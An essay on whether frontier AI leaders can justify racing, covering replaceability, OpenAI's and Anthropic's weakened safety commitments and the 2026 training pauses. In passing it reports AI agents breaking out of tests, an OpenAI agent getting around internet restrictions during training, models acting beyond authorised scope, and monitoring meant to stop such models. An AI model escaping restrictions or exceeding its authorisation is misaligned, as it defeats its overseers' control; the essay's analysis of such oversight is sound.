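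Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?* disputes Nefsky's solution. The worry is that if the men will feel exactly the same either way, the person with the pint might as well drink it. This is a serious problem for Nefsky's view when someone knows that their act will change nothing. Researchers seldom know this, since they don't know how many others will refuse or how hard it would be for the companies to replace them. For most of them, an estimate of expected effects like Kagan's will help a great deal in deciding whether to refuse, provided that it accounts for replacement.

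Judging acts by their expected effects can still give too crude an answer. Nefsky compares a woman who drives a large, inefficient car for fun almost every Sunday with one who occasionally drives to the woods. If a single trip by each produces the same emissions and about the same enjoyment, anyone judging by expected effects has to condemn both trips or neither. She thinks an adequate account must leave people some latitude. For AI, this could mean that a researcher who spends one summer at a frontier developer does nothing wrong, while someone who spends a career speeding up models does, even if a month's work by each has the same effect.

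### When everyone has the same excuse

Suppose three developers are level and no one else is close. Each says that if it stopped, the other two would carry on. Each is right, since with *L* at zero, pausing alone would gain no time. But if all three stop, there is no "someone else", at least until a fourth developer catches up. Each company's excuse depends on what the others plan to do, and the others are relying on the same excuse.

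George's rival is different because he wants the job whatever George does. The excuse is therefore stronger if at least one developer would build the technology even if all the others stopped. Amodei thinks authoritarian states would. If he is right, someone else will build it, but later. If such a state were six months behind, an agreement among all the developers ahead of it would delay the technology by up to six months, even if each of them pausing alone would have delayed it very little. And if that state is racing mainly because it fears the companies ahead of it, it is using the same excuse they are.

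Some developers have written this reasoning into their safety frameworks, which allow them to relax their safeguards if a rival goes ahead without similar ones. A company that sincerely believes this excuse should want an agreement with its rivals to stop, because it claims to build only what others would build anyway. If its rivals credibly offer to stop and it keeps going, it needs a different justification.

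## Promises to stop, and what competition did to them

A leader who expects to be tempted by this excuse can try to rule it out in advance. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and ignore any pleas for release. OpenAI in 2018 and Anthropic in 2023 made public promises that seemed to work similarly. Each promised to stop under certain conditions, at a time when it had far less to lose by stopping than it does now.

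### What makes a promise hold

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can gain by giving up some of their own options, provided others believe they can't get those options back. This kind of promise is usually credible only if others can see whether the promiser has kept it, the promiser would lose something by breaking it, and someone else can enforce it.

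In the original two-developer game, racing is always worth 1 more to A than slowing. Suppose A has promised to slow and loses 3 if anyone finds out it broke the promise. With a 50% chance of discovery, the expected loss is 1.5, so A keeps its promise. With a 25% chance, the expected loss is 0.75, so A races.

Outside enforcement matters because a company that can rewrite its promise can avoid the penalty for breaking it. If A loses only 0.5 in reputation by announcing a weaker policy, it will announce one and race, and the penalty of 3 will never apply. Odysseus avoided this problem by having his crew tie him to the mast and refuse to release him. In the race models, a developer can gain by committing itself to go slower, but only if it can't undo the commitment later.

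It is hard to tell whether an AI company is keeping a promise about capability. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed shared limits on superintelligence that would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts how a text continues. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's published figures also come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

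Binding yourself can also be a mistake. Odysseus knew the danger, but anyone making a promise about AI in 2018 or 2023 had to guess. If the guess turns out wrong, keeping the promise could do harm, and an honest leader would want to change it. But a leader who had given in to pressure would also say the guess was wrong.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

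The Charter doesn't name anyone outside OpenAI who would decide whether a rival was careful enough, and close enough to building AGI, for OpenAI to stop competing with it. It also commits OpenAI to being at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, and the better OpenAI does at that, the less likely it is to have to stop.

Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarises a post arguing that the condition is met, because Anthropic is the kind of project the Charter describes, and that OpenAI should therefore give up the race. Anthropic did get the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, though only a C+. But OpenAI would also have to accept that Anthropic is likely to build AGI first, and within two years. OpenAI can plausibly deny that while the two companies are at most a few months apart. The clause is therefore weakest in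 a close race, which is when competition does the most damage to safety.

OpenAI probably came closest to such an outcome in November 2023, when its directors held brief merger talks with Anthropic, but those talks resulted from the crisis over Altman's dismissal.

Earlier that year, in "Planning for AGI and beyond", OpenAI had cited the clause as part of a structure that gave it the right incentives. Another part was a cap on shareholders' returns, which OpenAI removed when it reorganised in 2025. In April 2026 it published new principles that don't mention stepping aside for another project, according to Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. In them, OpenAI acknowledges that it is a much larger force in the world than it was, and says it expects to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding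 further". The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so it is unclear whether the company still considers the promise binding.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally relied on "if-then" commitments. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains.

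The policy had some effect. In February 2025, days before Anthropic was due to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its safety staff worried that the model could help people create bioweapons. They offered to finish the extra tests in 72 hours by going without sleep, but Amodei told them to take longer, according to a profile in Bloomberg Businessweek. After almost a week they concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the delay "painful". It is a small example, since the company lost only days, but the policy did give a cautious leader a reason to delay a release.

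Anthropic also loosened the policy several times before the big rewrite. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level before building models at the level below. That May, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, it no longer required those safeguards to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk.

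Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, ended the general promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than safety. Third, some of the strictest safeguards, such as protection against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND had judged that level of protection "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but said this would undermine the policy's purpose.

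Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, mainly argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means it gave up the promise because of a problem it expected.

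### What Anthropic promises now

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, but the goals aren't binding. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met one goal almost three months early, in October 2026, by building an automated system to find ways around its biological-weapons safeguards. It also publishes regular risk reports, which outside experts must sometimes review.

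An appendix sets out when Anthropic would still delay. The last row of the table below describes the case that the appendix doesn't cover.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
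| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, or close to them, can make that argument | To delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A competitor is close behind and careless, or the evidence is unclear | To "strongly consider" pausing |

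This makes some sense, because pausing alone gains little time when rivals are close. The second row also describes how a player should behave in an assurance game. But the commitment there applies only if *all* the relevant competitors are careful, so one reckless company near the frontier is enough to release Anthropic from it.

The policy was soon tested. It counts a model as highly capable if the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research seems likely to double the rate of AI progress. (In Anthropic's example, if a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind its models by 9, a year at double speed would multiply it by 81.) On 9 November 2026 Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports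 that Anthropic told investors the next day that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The two statements are consistent because the second was about the company's overall progress rather than a single model.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that Anthropic's models crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. Outside observation like this makes a promise more credible. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data, and METR published a conclusion that the company had not reached.

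If Anthropic will soon have such a model, its promise in the first row depends on whether a competitor is close behind. The leading American developers are so close together that Anthropic could reasonably say it lacks clear evidence of a lead and doesn't have to delay. The promise therefore has much the same weakness as OpenAI's Charter, because it probably doesn't apply in a close race.

Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, complained that the new version "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop". Amodei answered Calvin's wider criticism of Anthropic with a list of costly decisions, including delaying its Mythos model and clashing with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these were costly but thinks circumstances forced several of them. Even if Anthropic deserves credit for every decision on the list, the list doesn't fully answer Calvin,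 because people must still trust the company to judge each case well, which a binding promise was meant to make unnecessary.

No outsider could have blocked the rewrite. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the fines are at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. Developers also write the frameworks themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a separate framework for the law. OpenAI (2026) published its version in May and kept its main framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

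### Clauses about careless rivals

OpenAI has a more direct way to relax its safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, it may not deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also needs safeguards during development. But if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark was among the critics when the clause appeared.

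Other developers had similar provisions. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework (2025) that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. The thresholds in Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025) depend on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a Meta model might not meet them if a rival's model already enabled the same catastrophe.

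The strength of this reasoning depends on the kind of danger. Suppose a rival's poorly guarded model creates a 10% chance of catastrophe. If the danger is that terrorists will use it to make a weapon, a second such model may add little risk, because they already have the first. If the danger is that people will lose control of a model, each model adds its own risk, and a second with an independent 10% chance of catastrophe raises the total to 19%. If OpenAI applies its own conditions honestly, it shouldn't be able to use the clause when the danger is loss of control.

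These clauses are fairly harmless as long as every developer is careful, since none should relax its safeguards first. But developers can misjudge each other. If four have such clauses and each has a 5% chance a year of wrongly concluding that a rival has dropped its safeguards, there is a 19% chance that at least one relaxes its own by mistake that year. The others would then have a real reason to follow. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the rival would limit how far this could go.

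The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a more basic complaint, that the 2025 version "isn't much of a commitment" to begin with, partly because OpenAI hadn't worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By 18 November it was requiring safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says these requirements slow the company's releases. At least in this case, OpenAI tightened its practices under intense competition, although it took the attack on Hugging Face to prompt the change.

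### Surrender or correction?

One reading of these changes is that incentives defeated good intentions, and the companies weakened their promises as they became harder to keep. Another is that the leaders honestly corrected promises that would have let less careful firms take the lead. Both readings support the claim that good people are not enough, since even an honest correction means that good people gave up a safeguard because their rivals hadn't adopted it. The readings differ on how much anyone should trust the next promise.

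On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed an important threshold for automated research. The same day, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, which it had promised to do even if the model didn't cross the threshold. Two weeks later, it replaced its policy. The timing looks suspicious, but a company honestly correcting a promise would also act when it saw that the promise was about to require something unworkable.

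Knowing who asked for the change would help more. It would more likely be a correction if safety staff pressed for it because they thought the old rules wasted effort, and more likely a surrender to competition if the request came from people responsible for revenue or fundraising. Internal emails could settle this, as they partly did for OpenAI's founding, but few outsiders have seen Anthropic's.

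Outsiders can more easily check whether the company uses its new freedom only when competition gives it a reason to. Dropping a safeguard that its main rivals had kept would be strong evidence of surrender. Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model is evidence against surrender. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic's smaller revisions of the policy are mixed. In April 2026 it gave the trust the power to approve outside reviewers. In July it stopped guaranteeing most staff access to the complete risk reports and instead promised access to at least 200 employees, saying that some of the information was too sensitive to share more widely.

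The case for correction also depends on who would have taken the lead if Anthropic had paused. The Future of Life Institute rated OpenAI only a little below Anthropic, so safety might have suffered little if OpenAI had moved ahead. The case is much stronger if the lead would probably have gone to xAI, which got an F, or to a state that ignored safety altogether.

If a company dropped its promise only because its rivals hadn't made the same one, it should welcome a law that binds them all. Amodei now calls for legislation that would limit the pace of AI, and Anthropic is considering a further update to its policy to keep people in control of AI development, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. But Calvin says that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal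 government to block a dangerous system. Amodei has since written that federal law should mostly set minimum requirements that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz quotes that passage with approval. If Congress takes up a bill with real penalties, the amendments Anthropic asks for will be better evidence of its motives than anything in its policy.

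## The pauses and delays of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause, yet both it and OpenAI held back work or releases several times before the year ended. No law required this, and no rival had agreed to do the same. Their experience therefore tests the premises that a developer loses ground if it slows down alone and that its slowing barely changes what the industry builds or when.

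### What stopped and what carried on

The table lists the main cases. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training, after pretraining, in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards it for doing well.

| Who and when | What stopped | What carried on | How long | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | General release of its Mythos model | Releases of other models | About four months | Alarming results in its own tests |
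| Anthropic, summer | Some training, and cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Other training and product releases | Several weeks for the training | Incidents during tests |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned training run | The launch of GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the large run | An incident during tests |
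| OpenAI, late September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Sales of released models | Until it had more safeguards | An incident during training |
| OpenAI, late September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on later versions | No new date | Poor results in internal tests |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |
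| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Sales of existing models | Until it gets better at detecting misuse | None named |
| Anthropic, from November | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | Safety and security work with the new model | 14 days after training | None named |

OpenAI said in a statement carried by PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* that it paused in August because more capable models had become riskier to develop and test inside the company. It restarted the large run ten days after announcing the pause, according to its "Path to Astra" (2026). In September, OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

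Anthropic disclosed its summer pause in a blog post, after reporting three incidents in July, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Amodei described the November measures in his second essay on pacing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that Anthropic has also delayed using one frontier model throughout the company.

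The training pauses and the pretraining delay restrain development more directly than holding back a release does. A company that doesn't sell a model can still use it in its own research, so the technology keeps advancing out of public view. In late November, people familiar with debates inside both companies said each had unreleased models far more capable than anything on sale, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

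The companies spent much of the time on security. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. It also began requiring restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is reviewing its training data and environments to improve alignment, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). OpenAI introduced monitoring that should alert staff to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes and stop the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time, Fortune (2026) reported. But even after the August pause, an OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions during training on 20 September.

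### What the companies gave up

OpenAI has never quantified the "real competitive cost" of its September pause, but Greg Brockman said the company paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. It later moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. These security efforts took up staff who could have been building products, but they don't show that either company fell behind its competitors.

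OpenAI may also have given up less than it seems. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September the company was so short of computing capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company that short of capacity can use some of the chips it frees by pausing training to serve paying customers.

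Neither company's revenue shows an obvious loss. Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter of 2026, although the company held Mythos back for most of the quarter. Growth fell to 45% in the third quarter, when a model of the same class was on general sale, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the slowdown on several unpopular models, problems with data retention and strong competition from GPT-6 Astra. Revenue might have grown faster in the second quarter with Mythos on sale, but nothing in the figures suggests this. OpenAI launched Astra days after restarting its largest run, and told investors that growth had accelerated afterwards.

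Amodei claimed in October that by holding back Mythos, Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, this is the year's clearest evidence that a developer that holds back alone loses ground. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic did struggle against OpenAI in the third quarter. But Amodei's estimate makes his own decision look good, and rivals would have narrowed the gap somewhat whatever Anthropic did.

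The cost of the November delay can't have appeared yet, because the model wouldn't have been on sale in 2026 anyway. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. If rivals' launches end a model's best earning period on a fixed date, a six-week delay could remove nearly a quarter of that period. But if the whole schedule moves back six weeks, Anthropic mostly earns the same money later.

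Anthropic warned in its prospectus that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). The warning confirms the risk but doesn't show how large it is, because companies have legal reasons to list every danger they can think of. The risks take up about 94 pages of this prospectus.

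### The share price on 30 November

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement and closed at $106.45. The rise added nearly $200 billion to the company's value. Either investors did not expect the six-week delay to do serious damage, or something else outweighed that concern.

Several other things could have moved the price. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close that day, which forces funds that track those indexes to buy. The delay was already partly public, since the prospectus had disclosed on 26 October that Anthropic was delaying pretraining by more than a month. Amodei's essay said that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday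 fell that day, and the same passage may have raised Anthropic's share price.

The shares were also volatile, and had fallen below their offer price of $83 only the week before. One day's rise is therefore weak evidence that investors reward restraint, though it counts against the idea that they will always punish a delay.

### What rivals did

Google showed no sign of slowing. Freedom Bunker reported that it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. That period includes the month when OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra and part of the month when Anthropic had planned to start pretraining. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

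Elon Musk publicly supported Amodei's call for pacing in September, but his company kept releasing models. Grok 4.6 had come out on 12 August, and Grok 4.7 was available for outside testing by December. Mark Zuckerberg publicly rejected a general slowdown, telling the laboratories to police themselves without a cartel or anyone's permission. But he said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

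Chinese developers released the weights of new flagship models nearly every month. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, published on 4 November, scored within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index, Freedom Bunker reported, and costs half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5.

OpenAI and Anthropic also kept competing with each other. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei had asked the industry to slow down, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol within minutes. Anthropic released two more models on 9 November, the month it had been due to start pretraining the next one. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, answered critics by saying, "We called for pacing, not pausing." Altman drew the same distinction in September. He wrote that pacing would be "well worth this cost" and that competitive pressure should never justify recklessness, according to Hindustan Times'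 *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’*.

These releases provide little evidence of how rivals respond to a pause. A model that comes out in October has usually been in development for months, so Google would probably have released most of the Gemini 4 series whatever its competitors did. Showing that a rival had sped up to exploit a pause, or slowed down because of it, would require evidence about training schedules or spending.

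OpenAI and Anthropic paused within weeks of each other in the summer, but each was responding to its own incidents. Altman told staff in September that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, but reaching agreement looked difficult. Tech Trenches notes that OpenAI's November proposal for shared limits had no numerical threshold, timetable or means of enforcement.

### How much of a lead six weeks uses up

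A company that pauses alone directly delays the frontier only if it is in the lead, and it is unclear which company led in November. Anthropic had just released its most powerful models, Google claimed first place in coding, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had stronger models that outsiders couldn't compare. If Anthropic was even slightly behind, its delay held back its own next model but did not directly delay the frontier.

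The lead over China leaves more room for delay. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six or seven months behind the leading American ones, so a six-week delay would use up a fifth to a quarter of the gap. It estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely, for example by training on the outputs of American models or copying methods that others have proved.

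The type of restraint therefore matters. If American companies hold back new releases, Chinese developers have less to learn from, and the real gap might not shrink. According to ChinaTalk, restricting computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. One company's restraint has a weaker effect than a national slowdown because Chinese developers can still learn from Google's latest model when they can't get Anthropic's.

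In his September essay, Amodei said that the lead over authoritarian states limits how far democracies can slow down. Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many people overrate China's position because they mistake its ambitions for achievements. If a government never says what lead is sufficient, it can always cite the race as a reason to put off slowing down.

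### How fast Anthropic was moving

Six weeks without progress matters more to a company that is improving quickly. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed its researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate covers well-specified tasks and that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

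METR based this mainly on a combined score from many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of the score, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

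METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it, mostly by assisting human researchers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates in informal polls, with some saying the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but that METR treated these as very weak evidence. A researcher who writes code much faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reported that METR also found that AI on its own couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

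Suppose Anthropic now makes progress twice as fast as it used to. If it stopped completely for six weeks in a year, it would still make 92 weeks' worth of its old progress in the other 46 weeks, 77% more than it used to make in a full year. To return to its old yearly pace, it would have to stop for half the year. If progress were only 1.3 times as fast, which is METR's low figure, the same six weeks would cancel about half of the speed-up. The actual delay slows progress less than a complete stop would, because smaller-scale research continues.

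Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, gave much the same reason in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. The reason is plausible, but a company protecting its trade secrets would also give it. Releases of more capable models don't show whether METR's estimate is right, because it relies partly on models that the public hasn't seen.

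Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR saw no major obstacle that would stop progress over the next year, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

### Is a 14-day wait worth anything?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks the 14-day wait is far too short to matter. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. After the second essay, he revised the lower speed to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He calculates that if people lose control of AI after six more generations of Claude, six 14-day waits would give humanity 84 more days.

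Even that is probably too generous, because Häggström assumes no progress happens during the wait. Anthropic's rule lets older models help with research, so the company loses only the extra speed the new model would have provided. If each new model made research twice as fast as the one before, a two-week wait would set research back a week, or 42 days over six generations. If each made it 10% faster, the total would be about eight days.

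The wait may be useful beyond the delay itself. Staff can study the new model before it starts shaping its successor, and safety researchers can use it during those two weeks while capability researchers can't. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and a small first step. But two weeks isn't long to discover a problem that a model might conceal, and Anthropic decides which work counts as safety. Amodei's essay suggests that an outside evaluator could judge such cases, though Tech Trenches finds no mention in it of anyone verifying the 14-day wait.

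Amodei wants a law requiring a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which by Häggström's method adds up to 12 to 18 months over six generations. Häggström objects that Anthropic won't adopt this wait until its rivals have to do the same. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or prevent it, unconditionally. The Trump adviser David Sacks, on the opposite side of the debate, similarly argues that if Amodei really believes AI could end humanity, he shouldn't be running Anthropic.

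Amodei doesn't accept Häggström's starting point, since he believes companies can build AI safely. He also has a reason not to wait 90 days alone, because his company could lose any lead it has over its American rivals. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its competitors if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement. A company with that business plan can accept a two-week wait much more easily than a three-month one.

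Häggström's principle works best for someone who thinks catastrophe is likely no matter who builds AI. On that view, even a few extra weeks are worth a large commercial loss. Someone who thinks the careful company's lead lowers the danger has to subtract the harm of giving up that lead from the benefit of the extra time. The disagreement then depends on how much safer that company is.

### Doubts about Anthropic's motives

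One critic on X, quoted by Freedom Bunker, suggested that Anthropic had missed its schedule and presented the delay as moral restraint. Tech Trenches is also sceptical, but accepts that the schedule did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. A training run can also be late for both commercial and safety reasons.

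Critics can also point to the stock-market listing as a motive. In October Anthropic described the delay in its prospectus as a risk to investors, and after the listing Amodei presented it as an example to the industry. Meanwhile, the products that bring in revenue came out on time. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic's warnings this year have repeatedly fallen close to a launch or financing event, but concedes that this doesn't prove anyone timed them. Such coincidences were hard to avoid in 2026, when the company released a model or raised money every few weeks. The essay also came too late to raise the price at which Anthropic sold its shares.

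Another objection to restraint is that it protects incumbents. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that if only laboratories with large legal teams can afford to follow the rules, those laboratories can keep everyone else out. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas the argument over AI is public. The objection applies better to the law Amodei wants than to the delay, because the delay gives his rivals an opportunity.

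Amodei warned in the essay against relying entirely on big technology companies to regulate themselves, as Tech Trenches points out. He was arguing for legislation, but his warning is also a fair reason to discount unverified accounts of his own company's restraint.

### Restraint before something goes wrong

Five of the eight measures in the table followed an incident or a bad test result. The longest of them with a known end was Anthropic's four-month delay of Mythos, when the company had concrete evidence that the model was dangerous. Competition evidently didn't prevent companies from stopping for weeks or months once they had such evidence. But waiting for such evidence is risky if the first clear sign of danger could be a catastrophe.

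The other three measures all came from Anthropic. Amodei says it delayed pretraining "proactively", but the delay came after a summer in which agents from both companies had broken out of their tests, and after several researchers had resigned or spoken out. The delay is the best example from 2026 of restraint without an immediate shock, but nobody can tell whether Anthropic would have delayed pretraining without these earlier events.

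Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, called OpenAI's August pause a positive sign. She argued that pacing means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By that test, the six weeks matter less than what Anthropic does in January. It has promised to extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. If it starts on time, outsiders will struggle to tell whether it met its standard or lowered it. A long extension, with no new incident and with Google still releasing models, would be much stronger evidence that a company can hold back on its own.

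## Responsibility, and acting together to change the incentives

A leader who can't hold back alone can still try to change the conditions everyone competes under. Whether leaders have a duty to try depends on who is responsible for the race, which none of them claims to have wanted.

### Who answers for a race nobody chose

The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote in "Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands" (1980) that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the results. People often blame whoever is at the top, who may have known little about what happened below, or they blame the whole organisation, which leaves no individual answerable. Thompson preferred to judge each person individually. A person is responsible for a result if their acts or omissions helped cause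 it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Several people can meet this test at once, and Thompson didn't accept that someone is excused because another person would have done the same.

Google's release of Bard is a typical case of the problem of many hands. Reviewers found that the chatbot wasn't ready, Jen Gennai added to their list of risks and passed it on, and a group of senior leaders approved the launch. Gennai said that the decision wasn't hers alone, and almost everyone involved in such a release could say the same. By Thompson's test, any leader who knew about the warnings and could have argued for waiting is responsible, however many others took part in the decision.

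The test is harder to apply to a whole industry, because its companies never met to set its pace. Each chief executive can truthfully say he decided only what his own company did. Pressure from rivals is a weak excuse, because a leader who would have lost market share by acting differently still had a choice.

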